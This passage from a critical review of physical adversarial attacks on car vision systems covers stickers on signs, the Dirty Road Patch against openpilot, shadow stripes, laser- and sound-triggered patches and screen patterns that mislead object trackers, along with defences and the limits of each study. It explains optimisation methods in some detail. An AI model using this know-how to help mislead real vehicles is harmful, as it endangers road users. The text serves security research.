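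However, memory does not explain the differences between the four cars. Car 1 stored nothing, yet no pattern hid a stop sign from it in 18 drives, probably because the patterns failed to transfer to it. Car 2, the only car that any attack fooled, stored stop signs. Wang and colleagues call memory one potential major factor.

The slow test speed also gave the software more chances to store the sign. Suppose a car can recognise a sign from 40 metres away and needs one second to store it. The sign is in range for about 18 seconds at 5 mph and about three at 30 mph. An attack with a 90% chance of hiding the sign in each second would hide it throughout the approach in 15% of drives at 5 mph and 73% at 30 mph. The parking-roof test may therefore understate how well hiding attacks would work at road speed, at least on cars that store signs.

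The assumption of independence is also doubtful. In Wang and colleagues' drives, every combination of pattern and car gave the same result all three times, which suggests that success depends mostly on the match between the two rather than on chance. If an attack tends to succeed or fail throughout a car's approach, hiding a real sign is easier, and inventing a false one harder, than the formula implies.

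Neither formula covers an attack that makes a car misread one sign as another, such as McAfee's tape. In that case, the car uses its last reading before a speed-limit sign if later detections replace the stored one, and its first reading if they don't. Wang and colleagues did not test which rule the cars follow.

They also tested only sign-hiding attacks on the cars, and relied on calculations to argue that an attack could make a car detect a sign that isn't there. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this second kind of attack on two production cars from leading brands. They used a text-to-image generator to create pictures that look to people like logos or graffiti but that sign-recognition software detects as a stop sign or a speed-limit sign. Across different sign types and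 positions, the attack succeeded 97% of the time overall. In a driving simulator, the false stop signs caused unnecessary emergency stops in every run.

That result fits the theory well, though it is not fully independent, since two members of Wang's team also worked on it. It also depends on people not recognising the picture as a sign; otherwise the attacker has only made an ordinary fake. In Ma and colleagues' survey, 68% of participants identified pictures from an earlier text-to-image method as traffic signs. Their own method suppresses letters and numbers to avoid this.

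### Plain rectangles, small cars and a laser

Most attacks on existing signs need a separate pattern for each type of sign. Etim and Szefer (2025), in *Adversarial Universal Stickers*, looked for one sticker that would work in the same place on any sign. Their stickers are plain black or white rectangles, and they tried every position that fits on all the signs to find the best one. They repeated this search for sticker widths and heights from 5% to 50% of the sign.

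The most effective single black sticker measured 40% by 50% of the sign's dimensions, and the network's average confidence in the wrong labels was above 80%. The most effective white sticker was smaller, and the average confidence was about 42%. The most common wrong label was "pedestrian crossing". Larger black stickers were generally more effective at misleading the network, as expected if much of the effect comes from covering the sign.

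Etim and Szefer's test is too narrow to support the word "universal". They used one network, the same LISA-CNN design that Eykholt and colleagues attacked in 2017, and three Street View pictures, showing a stop, a yield and a merge sign. They added the stickers to the pictures digitally, and chose the stickers' positions using the same three pictures on which they report success. It is unknown whether the stickers would work on other signs, or on other photos of the same signs.

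A small printed sign takes up less of the camera image than a full-sized sign at the same distance. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) tested patches along the edges of signs printed on A4 paper. An A4 sheet is 21 cm wide and the stop sign in Eykholt and colleagues' test measured 76 cm, so a paper sign three metres away takes up about as much of the image as a real one at eleven metres. Success at three metres therefore does not show how well the patch would work on a full-sized sign at close range, where the sign fills much more of the frame.

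In *Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection*, D'Urso, Sakib and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of distance and size more carefully, using a small research car called the QCar. They trained a detector on images matched to the car's own camera and used an image generator to make three patches, starting from pictures of a peacock, a dog and a bear. They attached printed copies to a stop sign in three sizes and three places, and tested them at five distances from 30 to 90 centimetres. As a control, they did the same with plain white and black squares. The car and sign stood still while the detector ran for 15 seconds per set-up.

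The table gives the results for the largest patches, averaged over the three placements. The column for computed patches is the mean of the three designs.

| Distance | Confidence in "stop", no patch | Drop with computed patch | Drop with white square | Drop with black square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 m | 0.78 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| 0.38 m | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| 0.45 m | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
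| 0.60 m | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| 0.90 m | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

Up close, the computed patches lowered confidence somewhat more than the squares did. From 45 centimetres onwards, at least one of the squares lowered it more than the average computed patch, and most of the drops were smaller than the difference in confidence between 38 and 45 centimetres with no patch on the sign. The clearest evidence that the pattern itself matters comes from the smallest patches at 30 centimetres, where the computed designs lowered confidence by 0.13 to 0.22, while white and black squares of the same size did not lower it at all.

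The results also varied with placement, but the published table averages over the three positions, so it does not show which was worst for the detector. The car may still detect a sign when confidence drops. At 30 centimetres, the large patches left an average confidence of about 0.43, and whether the software would act on that depends on its threshold. D'Urso and colleagues plan to connect the detector to the brakes in a later test.

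*L-HAWK* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a different kind of attack and claims a sevenfold gain in attack distance. It uses a patch that stays harmless until someone points a laser at the car's camera. Many car cameras record an image row by row, so a pulsing laser leaves a coloured stripe across part of it. An optimiser computes the patch and the stripe together, and only the combination misleads the model. The attacker can therefore target one car without affecting the rest of the traffic.

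Liu and colleagues report an average success rate of 91.9% at 50 metres for a sticker attack triggered by a laser beam. That is about seven times the distance tested for TPatch, an earlier attack that used sound to disturb the camera's image stabilisation and reached 59% at 7 metres. The laser trigger has a longer range because the beam stays strong over a greater distance than sound, but this does not show that an ordinary sticker now works from seven times as far away. Liu and colleagues also assume that the attacker owns the same model of camera, can hit its lens with the beam, and either knows which type of detector the car uses or can rely on an attack designed for one detector working on another.

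### From a laboratory rate to a car on sale

A laboratory success rate usually comes from testing an attack on one network with a set of frames, where the attacker knows that network. It can prove that a weakness exists, but the drives on the parking roof give little reason to use it to predict whether an attack will work on a particular car, or even to rank attacks.

Tests that reproduce more of how the car works predict attack success more accurately. When Wang and colleagues tried the three hiding attacks on six public models that had not been used to compute the patterns, the models missed the signs in 39.1% of frames on average. Allowing for memory lowered the estimate to 12.6%, much closer to the 6.67% they measured on the cars. Some of that agreement may be luck, because the calculation assumed speeds of 25 to 35 mph and the cars drove at 5 mph. The prediction that making a car detect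 a nonexistent sign would be easier than hiding a real one has also been correct so far, on two cars.

An average over several cars can mislead as well. The average failure rate in Wang and colleagues' test was 6.67%, but no single car had a rate near that. Four of the five sign functions never failed, while the fifth, in Car 2, failed every time with two of the patterns and never with the other four. The average therefore understates the risk to Car 2 from an attacker who uses one of those two patterns. Wang and colleagues don't know why that car was more vulnerable than the academic models. They suggest that its manufacturer may have set the detector to avoid false alarms, or that it may use an older model design because new ones take years to reach production.

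The consequences also depend on how the car uses a sign. Wang and colleagues recorded what the cars displayed to the driver, and a missing stop-sign icon matters little to a driver who is watching the road. In McAfee's test, the cruise control used the false speed limit and the car began to accelerate.

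## Patches, stickers and shadows on the road surface

In the sign tests, the worst outcome was a false speed limit that the cruise control followed. A false lane line instead affects the steering, which automated lane centring adjusts many times a second while the driver only watches.

Most research on road-surface patches, stickers and shadows concerns openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system from Comma.ai. Owners mount a camera device in the car and connect it to the car's electronics. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports that openpilot supports more than 300 car models and has over 10,000 users. Only a tiny share of cars with lane centring use it, but researchers can read its code and compute gradients through its networks, which is much harder with a carmaker's own system.

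### From lane points to a steering angle

Sato and colleagues mainly attacked openpilot 0.7.0, which dates from December 2019. Its network receives a 512-by-256-pixel image twenty times a second, along with 512 numbers from its processing of the previous frame. It outputs the left lane line, the right lane line and a predicted driving path. Each is a line of 192 points spaced one metre apart, with an uncertainty for every point and a confidence for the whole line.

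The software then fits a cubic curve to each line, which gives the sideways position *y* at a distance *d* ahead as *y* = *a* + *bd* + *cd*² + *ed*³. The desired path is an average of the three curves, with more weight given to the more certain lines. If the software used only the two lane lines, weighted equally, a pattern that bent the left line by one metre at some distance without affecting the right line would move the path by half a metre there. Next, a controller uses a simple model of the car to find the steering plan that best follows the path. Finally, the software turns the steering towards the requested angle by at most 0.25° every 10 milliseconds.

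Because of that limit, one fooled frame shifts the car by only about 0.3 millimetres at 72 km/h, but the shift grows much faster than the number of fooled frames. When the steering turns at the limit, its angle grows in proportion to time, the car's heading changes with the square of time, and its sideways position with the cube. If the limit applies to the steering wheel, a car with 2.7 metres between its axles and a steering wheel that turns 15° for each degree at the front wheels shifts by roughly 0.7 × *t*³ metres after *t* seconds at 72 km/h.

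| Time with steering at the limit | Camera frames | Sideways shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 s | 5 | 1 cm |
| 0.5 s | 10 | 9 cm |
| 0.75 s | 15 | 30 cm |
| 1 s | 20 | 72 cm |

A driver would see little drift in the first half second, and more than half of the first second's drift comes in its last quarter. This is the best case for an attacker, because it assumes that every frame makes the car steer further in the same direction. To push the car out of its lane this quickly, a pattern has to keep working for 15 to 20 frames in a row while the drift changes the camera's view.

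### Computing a pattern for a car that drifts

Expectation over transformation averages over randomly chosen views, without regard to the order in which a camera records them. For their Dirty Road Patch, Sato and colleagues instead simulated the drive that the pattern itself would cause. They started from camera frames recorded on one normal drive along the road. For each frame, their software does the following:

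1. It warps the frame into a bird's-eye view, as if the camera looked straight down. A metre of road then covers the same number of pixels everywhere, so the software can insert the patch at a fixed place on the road.
2. It shifts and rotates this view to match the drift so far, and warps it back into the camera's normal view.
3. It runs the lane centring software on the result to get a steering angle.
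4. It feeds that angle into a motion model, a set of equations that treats the car as a bicycle with one front and one rear wheel, to calculate where the car will be in the next frame.

At the end of the clip, the optimiser computes a gradient for every frame, converts the gradients to the bird's-eye view and averages them, giving more weight to frames in which the patch covers more pixels. Without this weighting, the early frames, which show the whole patch but at a small size, would dominate the average. The optimiser then adjusts the pattern and simulates the drive again, because the new pattern will send the car along a different path. It stops once the simulated car has drifted far enough.

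The obvious quantity to optimise is the steering angle, but the controller's calculations do not provide a usable gradient. Sato and colleagues used a substitute, the lane-bending objective, which in simplified form is:

minimise over Δ: −*s* · Σ ρ′(*t*, *d*) + λ · ‖Δ‖

Here Δ is the brightness that the optimiser adds to the patch, and ρ′(*t*, *d*) is the slope of the desired path *d* metres ahead in frame *t*. The sum runs over all frames and distances, and *s* is +1 for an attack to the left and −1 for an attack to the right. A path straight along the lane has a slope of zero everywhere. If the path veers left by 5 centimetres per metre, the slope is 0.05 at every point, and the sum over 50 points and 20 frames is 50. The second term penalises bright patterns, with weight λ.

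Further rules make the pattern look like dirt. The patch is the colour of asphalt, and the optimiser may lighten only half of its pixels, using only grey, and must keep them darker than lane paint. Where the patch covers a real lane line, it carries an identical line in the same place. The attack therefore has to move the network's lane points away from correct markings that are still visible.

### Eighty scenes from recorded drives

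For the main test, Sato and colleagues chose 40 ten-second clips, half on highways and half on local roads, from a Toyota RAV4's drives between San Jose and San Francisco. For each clip, they computed one patch to push the car left and another to push it right, which made 80 scenes. An attack succeeded if the simulated car drifted 0.735 metres on a highway or 0.285 metres on a local road within 2.5 seconds.

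The attack succeeded in 97.5% of scenes at the faintest of three brightness settings and in all scenes at the other two. Successful attacks took about 0.9 seconds on average, close to the rough calculation above.

Patches this effective were up to 36 metres long and 5.4 metres wide, compared with 3.6 metres for a standard American highway lane. To see what the simulated drift contributed, the researchers compared their method with two simpler ones. One kept the lane-bending objective but applied expectation over transformation to a single frame. The other searched exhaustively for the most effective straight white line to draw across the same area.

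| Length of patch | Dirty Road Patch | Single frame with random views | Best white line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 66.3% of scenes | 0% | 2.5% |
| 18 m | 82.5% | 8.8% | 13.8% |
| 24 m | 90.8% | 21.3% | 31.3% |
| 36 m | 100% | 50% | 53.8% |

A short patch usually works if the attacker simulates the drift, and never works otherwise. At 36 metres, though, even a plain white line pushed the car out of its lane in more than half of the scenes, so much of the effect at that length comes from size alone. When the researchers divided the patch area into 15 sections and covered only the eight with the strongest patterns, the attack still succeeded in 93.8% of scenes. With six sections, it succeeded in 76.3%.

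Neither of the simpler methods used a random dirt pattern of the same size and brightness, which would have shown how much an ordinary stain affects the system. There is some evidence that the effect can be large. *LanEvil* (2024), a benchmark for lane detection, tested openpilot in a simulator on roads with damage and tyre marks that nobody had optimised as an attack. Road damage led to a drift of more than 0.285 metres within 2.5 seconds in 92.31% of frames. In the scenes with tyre marks, openpilot made errors in nearly all frames, and the car hit a wall. The researchers built these stretches of road for the test, so the figures do not show how often real road damage misleads a car. But they make a high success rate for a computed patch hard to interpret without a comparison with ordinary dirt.

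The Dirty Road Patch also worked on cars that approached off-centre. From 27 starting positions, some of them almost at the edge of the lane, it succeeded in at least 88% of scenes. Patches computed on one of three openpilot versions worked less reliably on the other two, succeeding 63% of the time on average. All three versions came from one company, and Sato and colleagues could not test whether the patches would transfer to a Tesla or a Cadillac.

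### Whether a driver would step in

The 2.5-second limit comes from a California handbook for commercial drivers, which allows 1.75 seconds to perceive a hazard and 0.75 to 1 second to react. Sato and colleagues consider it conservative, because drivers who rely on automation may be slower. They cite a simulator study in which 40% of drivers failed to prevent a crash 6.2 seconds after Tesla's Autopilot stopped working properly.

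A driver who recognised the patch as a danger could take over before the car reached it. To find out how many would, the researchers showed 100 people with driving experience still images of a local road, ending one second before the car would leave its lane. With the most visible pattern, fewer than 25% said they would take over by then. With the two fainter patterns, fewer than 15% said they would take over by 2.5 seconds before the car left its lane, about as many as for a patch without dirt.

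The survey accepted only people who trusted the lane-centring system on the unaltered road. This suits the study of an attack on people who use such systems, but it leaves out warier drivers. The survey also asked about the road's appearance, whereas a driver in a real car would feel the steering wheel turn.

Chen and colleagues simulated what happens when the driver reacts to the drift instead. They imitated a patch's effect by changing the curvature that openpilot's network predicted when the car crossed the place where a patch would be. This altered the steering by up to 10°. Without any intervention, all of these drives ended with the car leaving its lane or hitting a vehicle beside it. They then added a simulated driver who steers back after a lane departure warning, or when the car comes within half a metre of a lane line.

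| Driver's reaction time | Accidents prevented |
|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 77.5% |
| 1.5 s | 55.8% |
| 2.0 s | 58.1% |
| 2.5 s | 48.3% |
| 3.0 s | 52.5% |
| 3.5 s | 40.0% |

An average driver therefore has some chance of avoiding a crash, at least with an error of this size, so an attack that beats the 2.5-second limit will not necessarily cause one. But a patch that works as designed may make the system request more steering than Chen and colleagues simulated. In a small-scale test by Sato and colleagues, a printed patch led openpilot to request more than 24° of steering.

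Automatic emergency braking with its own independent sensor prevented 40.8% of the accidents in Chen and colleagues' drives, even though it is designed to stop a car from hitting something ahead. In these drives the car was speeding up towards the vehicle in front, so the brakes stopped it before it left the lane. Emergency braking would not help on the empty road that Sato and colleagues assume.

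### A paper road, a simulator and a Camry

For one test, Sato and colleagues printed a road and a patch on paper at one-twelfth scale and pointed openpilot's camera at them. They had calculated that the patch would make openpilot request a steering angle of 23.4° to the left, and the measured angle was 24.5°. Without the patch, openpilot requested 0.9° to the right. With the patch, the angle stayed above 20° in 12 lighting conditions and above 23° from 45 camera positions.

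The camera's automatic exposure helped the attack because it kept the pattern's brightness in the image nearly constant. The brightest light tested, 1,210 lux, matched an overcast midday, and bright sunlight is about ninety times stronger. The camera stood still during each measurement, so the test covered printing, light and viewing angle but not motion.

In a driving simulator, the researchers placed a patch 70 metres long on a highway next to a concrete barrier, and another on a local road with an oncoming truck. The car hit the barrier or the truck in every run, from all 18 starting positions. It drifted the required distance in an average of 0.97 seconds on the highway and 1.36 seconds on the local road.

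The researchers also drove a 2019 Toyota Camry with openpilot at about 45 km/h toward cardboard boxes just outside its lane. They replaced the output of the lane detection network with false lane lines saved from the simulator, rather than putting a patch on the road. The car hit the boxes in all ten drives with the false lines and in none of the ten without them.

The Camry's safety features did little to prevent this. The lane departure warning did not go off because it used the same false lane lines. The collision warning sounded in five of the ten drives, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, and the automatic emergency brakes never engaged. This part of the test shows convincingly what a car does once lane detection has failed.

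Sato and colleagues have shown that a printed pattern can still work when captured by a camera, that a car's drift can build up over simulated frames, and that a real car follows false lane lines into an obstacle. They did not test all three in one drive because they had no private track and openpilot would not engage below 45 km/h. Their results are therefore not evidence that a patch on a real road would make lane detection fail in a moving car.

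### Why simple image filters failed

Some defences alter the image before it reaches the network, to try to destroy the pattern. Sato and colleagues tested five: JPEG compression, fewer brightness levels per colour, random noise, a blur that replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours, and an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. They varied the strength of each and measured how often the attack succeeded and how often the car kept its lane without an attack.

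All five filters could lower the Dirty Road Patch attack's success rate, but only at strengths that also made the car leave its lane on roads without a patch. At settings that left normal driving intact, the attack still succeeded in 99% to 100% of scenes. This is probably because the filters are designed to remove changes too faint for people to see. The patch consists of visible blotches of about the same scale and contrast as worn lane markings, so a filter that removes the blotches tends to damage the markings too.

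### Stickers and projected lines

Researchers' attacks on Teslas have mostly used something closer to a fake lane line. In 2019, Tencent's Keen Security Lab put white stickers on a stretch of road without lane lines, and Tesla's Autopilot followed them as if they were a lane line. The stickers covered less than five metres. *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (Sato and Chen, 2021) reports that they led a Model S towards the adjacent lane. As with McAfee's tape on the speed-limit sign, the error is partly understandable, because a row of white marks on bare asphalt resembles a lane line.

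On a road that already has lane lines, a few stickers are probably much less effective. In Sato and colleagues' comparison, the most effective white line within a 12-metre area fooled openpilot in only 2.5% of scenes. Openpilot is a different system from Tesla's, so this result is only a rough guide.

Jing and colleagues attacked Tesla's lane detection more systematically in *Too Good to Be Safe* (2021). They computed where to place small marks in a digital image, then reproduced them on a real road, where the marks misled the detector. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2026) points out that this attack requires reverse-engineering Autopilot to extract its camera and lane images, and repeating the computation for each location.

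Attackers can also use projected light instead of stickers. Sato and Chen mention another team that misled a Model S at night by projecting fake lane lines onto the road from a drone. A projection leaves nothing on the road for investigators to find, but the attacker needs darkness and a drone in the right place as the car passes.

Sato and Chen also tested whether the lane detector's design matters. They attacked four public models, each of which detects lanes by a different method, in 60 scenes from recorded highway drives. The table shows the share of lane points that each model placed within 20 pixels of the true line.

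| How the model finds lanes | No attack | Patch, white-box | Patch, black-box | Drawn line, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusts straight candidate lines | 94% | 51% | 87% | 78% |
| Labels every pixel | 89% | 58% | 86% | 72% |
| Picks one pixel in each image row | 87% | 36% | 83% | 58% |
| Predicts curves directly | 72% | 53% | 65% | 68% |

When the attacker had full knowledge of the model (white-box access), the dirt-like patch did the most harm to all four models. When the attacker could only query the model, a drawn line worked better in three of the four cases. Much of the elaborate patch's advantage therefore depends on white-box access, which is easy to get for openpilot but hard to get for most other systems.

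Pixel accuracy also poorly predicts where the car will go. If the software detects both lane lines too far to the left but parallel to the real ones, the car can still drive straight, but a small bend in the detected lines close to the car affects the steering at once. Sato and Chen connected the four models to openpilot's steering controller and simulated whole drives. The model that was most robust by pixel accuracy was the least robust in these simulations.

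### Bright stripes inside a shadow

The shadow attack also imitates lane lines, but it uses sunlight, so the attacker doesn't have to touch the road. An opaque canopy beside the road casts a shadow across the lane, and sunlight passing through two slots in the canopy forms bright stripes that look like painted lines to a lane detector.

*On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* attributes the effect to software that lightens shadows before detecting lanes. Such software can treat a bright area inside a shadow as unshaded road and keep it as a sharp, line-like shape. The experiments do not rule out the simpler explanation that a long bright stripe on dark ground resembles lane paint whether or not the software corrects for shadows.

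The researchers used evolutionary search to vary the stripes' length, width, angle and distance from the real lane line. They tested the stripes on three detectors and kept the versions that fooled the most detectors. Stripes about as wide as lane paint, longer than 10 metres and nearly parallel to the lane fooled all three.

The researchers then tested openpilot 0.9.5 in a simulator. A single stripe misled the software only briefly before it returned to following the real lane lines or the curb, so the car stayed on course. Two parallel stripes formed a false lane, which the car followed. The researchers ran three scenarios (a missed left turn, a head-on collision and a drift off the road) at five speeds from 10 to 60 mph. The longest stripes, 35 metres, succeeded in 93.33% of cases, which corresponds to 14 of the 15 combinations of scenario and speed.

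Researchers moved openpilot's camera along a miniature road towards a pair of stripes under different lighting. With dim stripes, at about 40 lux, the camera travelled 63.5 centimetres before the software mistook a stripe for a lane line. At 757 lux, it travelled only 10 centimetres.

The last test was more complete than the Camry test because it used a real car, real sunlight and openpilot's own lane detection. A 2022 Honda Civic running openpilot drove along a marked lane in a closed area. The software mistook first one stripe and then the other for a lane line, and the car steered between them into cardboard barriers.

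However, the real lane's lines were only 1.6 metres apart, less than half the width of a highway lane and narrower than the Civic itself. That alone may have led Openpilot to rate the false lane as more plausible than the real one. The description of the test gives neither the car's speed nor the number of drives, so the test shows that the attack can work, but not how often it does or whether a driver would have had time to react.

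Viewers watching on video missed the stripes in 80% of trials on a clear day and in 85% on a wet road. In a clear-day video without an attack, they reported nothing unusual in 86% of trials, so the stripes hardly changed what people reported. The simulated car moved at only 8 to 12 km/h, which gave viewers more time to spot the stripes than a driver would normally have.

The usual image filters did little here too. Noise and blur stopped almost none of the false detections, and reducing the number of brightness levels stopped at most about 18%. JPEG compression at the lowest quality stopped 39% to 45%, but that setting visibly degrades the whole image. Tracking the lane lines from frame to frame worked better, preventing the software from accepting a false lane in 58.5% to 68% of cases.

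Unlike attacks that use paint or a printed patch, this one depends on direct sunlight. The stripes move during the day, so a fixed canopy lines them up with the lane only for a time, and the attack does not work when clouds block the sun.

### Systems that plan a path directly

Openpilot has changed a great deal since Sato and colleagues attacked it. Chen and colleagues describe version 0.9.7 as an end-to-end design. The lane detection network in version 0.7.0 had about 3.8 million parameters. A recent model called Cinque has about 382 million, according to figures in *Lao Siji* (2026), a paper on retraining it.

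These changes could help attackers or defenders. The lane-bending objective bends a path that the software calculates from detected lane lines, and a system that outputs a planned path may no longer calculate one that way. But if the network outputs the path, an attacker with white-box access does not need this objective, because they can compute a gradient for the path directly, much as earlier attacks on end-to-end research models did with the steering angle. A larger network trained on more varied data may be better at ignoring dirt on the road, but size alone does not guarantee this.

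No published paper seems to report a test of an optimised road patch on these newer versions. The shadow attack on version 0.9.5 comes closest. Chen and colleagues used version 0.9.7, but they inserted the error after the network, so their results show what happens if a patch works but not whether one would.

*Off the Rails* (2026) tested adversarial patches on end-to-end research planners, using recorded driving data. The patches mainly caused frontal collisions, and none made a planner leave the road or drive the wrong way. One planner barely reacted to the patches but did much worse when the attack could change the digital image directly, so the limits of the patches may explain its resistance more than its own robustness does. The Dirty Road Patch is a different threat because it can push the car off the road. It is unclear whether this difference comes from the planners or from the design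 of the patches.

### Dry, wet or icy

A camera can also help a car judge how slippery the road is. Typically, a network trained on labelled photographs sorts images of the road surface into classes such as dry, wet, snowy or icy. Wet asphalt looks darker and reflects the sky and other cars' lights, while snow is bright and hides the texture of the road. Clear ice is hard to classify because it can look like a wet road or bare asphalt. A camera cannot measure grip, so cars also estimate it from how much the wheels slip during braking or acceleration.

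The attacks on the road surface described above all target lane detection or the planned path, not this kind of classification. A printed pattern could in principle mislead a surface classifier as it can other image classifiers, but this is an inference from how these networks work. A car that also measures wheel slip would have a second source of information about the surface.

Grip affects how well a car recovers from an attack on its steering. Chen and colleagues repeated their simulated drives with less friction between tyres and road, leaving the camera images unchanged. At normal friction, a driver, basic limits on the car's commands, and emergency braking that relied on the corrupted camera data could together prevent 47.3% of accidents from false steering. The share was 45.8% at half the normal friction, as in heavy rain, and 18.3% at a quarter, as on ice.

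## Patches on vehicles and at the roadside

A pattern on the road surface misleads a car by bending the lane line it detects. A pattern on the back of a van or the wall of a bus shelter can change which objects the car detects, where it locates them and, in some newer systems, the driving decision. Attackers can aim for four effects.

| Effect | What the attack changes | What the car may do |
|---|---|---|
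| Hiding an object | The object's confidence score, which falls until the software discards the entry | Fail to brake |
| Inventing an object | The score of a box in an empty place, which rises until the software keeps it | Brake or swerve for nothing |
| Shifting an object | The position of the box, or the estimated distance | Drive into a car ahead, or brake for one at the roadside |
| Changing the decision | The action or sentence that the model outputs | Accelerate or turn at the wrong moment |

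Shifting an object in the detector's output is harder than hiding or inventing one, because the attacker has to suppress the correct bounding box and also create a false one with the intended position and shape.

### Hiding objects from an unfamiliar detector

An attacker who cannot inspect a car's detector needs a patch that is developed on other detectors but also works on that one. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, optimised a patch against two public detectors at once, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. As they did so, they repeatedly adjusted the weight given to each detector and blanked out random parts of the patch, so that its effect would not depend on a few pixels.

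They then pasted the patch onto objects in photographs and measured mean average precision, a score out of 100 that falls when a detector misses objects or reports false ones. They computed the main patch without using the third detector, SSD, so its column shows how well the patch transfers to a new detector. The table gives results for MS-COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs.

| Patch | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD |
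|---|---|---|---|
| Plain grey | 58.9 | 47.0 | 56.9 |
| Earlier patch, computed on YOLOv5 alone | 25.2 | 33.6 | 37.5 |
| New patch, computed on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN | 23.6 | 29.3 | 32.1 |
| Same method, computed on YOLOv5 and SSD | 33.1 | 33.9 | 21.0 |

Compared with the grey patch, the new patch lowered SSD's score by about 25 points. A patch computed partly on SSD lowered it by 36, so the new patch achieved roughly two thirds of that effect without being computed on SSD. But the earlier patch, computed on a single detector, had already lowered the score by 19. The adjustable weighting, which the paper presents as a main advance, accounts for only 0.1 points on SSD.

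These figures come from digital images. Zhu and colleagues also placed the patch on trucks in CARLA, a driving simulator, and filmed printed copies outdoors, but for those tests they give only example pictures, not success rates.

### Inventing a vehicle

An attacker usually has to attach something to a car to hide it, but making a detector report a car that isn't there requires only a place to put a pattern. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!*, designed posters that resemble asphalt but make a detector report a vehicle on an empty stretch of road. They produced the posters, each two metres by four, with an image generator trained on drone photographs of roads.

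The researchers inserted posters into recorded street scenes at 2,000 places, 7 to 10 metres from the car. They counted a poster as successful if the detector reported an object within two metres of its centre. The success rate ranged from 37% to 63% across six detectors. Random patterns reached at most 8%, though a flat photograph of a real car reached 45% on one detector.

The researchers tailored each poster to the scene in which they tested it, and without that step the 63% fell to 23%. They also made success easier by counting detections with a confidence as low as 0.1, which a car's software might ignore. In physical tests with a printed poster and a detector they had trained for their own camera, the success rate ranged from 19.5% indoors to 49.4% in sunlight.

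### A patch that waits for a sound

An ordinary patch can affect every car that passes, so a test vehicle may reveal it before the intended victim arrives. In *TPatch*, Zhu, Ji and colleagues (2023) tried to avoid this with a patch that stays harmless until the attacker directs a sound at one car's camera. Cameras with image stabilisation measure their own shaking and compensate for it. Ultrasound can make the motion sensor register shaking that isn't there, and the compensation then blurs an otherwise sharp picture.

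The researchers measured the blur that sound produced in a real camera and built it into the optimisation. The loss rewarded false detections when the simulated image had this blur and penalised them under other conditions, such as the vibration of normal driving. The method could hide objects from a detector, make it detect objects that were not there, or change a classifier's label.

In outdoor drives with a real vehicle, the highest success rates over 150 consecutive frames were 100% for hiding objects and 86.4% for inventing them. The attacker needs a camera of the same model to study, and a sound source on the target car, in a car behind it or at the roadside. The laser-triggered sign patch of 2025 uses the same principle at a longer range.

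### Moving a car that stays in plain view

Hiding a car for long enough to cause a crash is difficult, because tracking software keeps an object for a while after the detector loses it. *ControlLoc* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that an attack on the detector alone must succeed in at least 98% of 60 consecutive frames, so it can fail in only one. The paper's own attack needs about three frames, because it makes the tracker carry the error forward.

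A tracker links a newly detected box to an object it already follows if the two boxes overlap enough. The usual measure is the area that the boxes share, divided by the total area they cover. For a box of width *w* that moves sideways by *s*, the overlap is

(*w* − *s*) / (*w* + *s*)

If the tracker accepts any overlap of at least 0.5, the box around a car 1.8 metres wide can jump 0.6 metres and still count as the same car. The tracker then calculates that the car is moving sideways and predicts that it will continue. Once the attack stops, the detector finds the car in its true position again, but by then the prediction has moved too far to match. The tracker therefore treats the car as a new object, which it accepts only after several consistent frames.

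Ma and colleagues use this error in two ways. In a "move-out" attack, the car ahead seems to slide towards the roadside, and the car behind does not brake for it. In a "move-in" attack, a car parked at the roadside seems to pull out, and an approaching car makes an emergency stop.

The first of the method's two stages searches for the best place for the patch on the back of the target car. An optimiser estimates how strongly changes in each area would affect the detector, and the software picks the patch-sized rectangle with the highest average estimated effect. In one comparison, patches in the chosen place succeeded in 85% of cases, compared with 20% for patches placed at random on the back of the car.

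The second stage computes the pattern. The software first picks the false position, which is the largest shift in the desired direction that still overlaps enough with the real box. It then works with two losses. A score loss raises the confidence of the false box and lowers that of the real one, while a position loss pulls the false box towards the chosen place and shape. When Ma and colleagues simply added the two losses together, progress on one held back the other. They therefore used one at a time:

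- the position loss, if the detector reports the false box and no longer reports the real one
- the score loss in all other cases

After the box has jumped, a second pattern hides the car from the detector for a few frames. A printed sticker cannot switch patterns, so the attack uses a screen. Ma and colleagues inserted one frame with the first pattern and three frames with the second into an ordinary advertising video. They assume the attacker has full knowledge of the detector and knows how much overlap the tracker requires.

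The reported average success rate of 98.1% comes from recorded clips in two public driving datasets, with the patterns added digitally. The researchers combined four detectors with four trackers and used ten clips per dataset for each of the two goals. A trial succeeded if, at the end of the attack, the tracker could no longer match the detected car to any object it was following. Losing track of a car in this way may or may not lead to a crash.

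For the physical test, the researchers mounted a 32-inch screen on the back of a real car and filmed it from an approaching vehicle. They recorded five clips in each of 72 scenes, which combined four sideways positions, three lighting conditions and six backgrounds. They then ran the clips through the detector and tracker of Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. The attack succeeded in 79% of clips. The rate was 87% on a cloudy day, 77% in sunshine, which made the screen look dimmer, and 73% at night, when the screen caused glare. Move-in attacks succeeded 87% of the time and move-out attacks 70.5%.

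Apollo did not control the filming vehicle in this test, so Ma and colleagues fed the shifts they had measured into Apollo in a driving simulator to estimate whether a car would brake or crash. Their abstract reports collisions in 72.5% of runs and unnecessary emergency stops in 96.3%, but their detailed results give 72.1% for move-out attacks and 82.9% for move-in attacks. The attack was less effective at 10 km/h because the false track could expire before the car reached the vehicle ahead. They did not test a commercial system.

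### Stripes and stereo cameras

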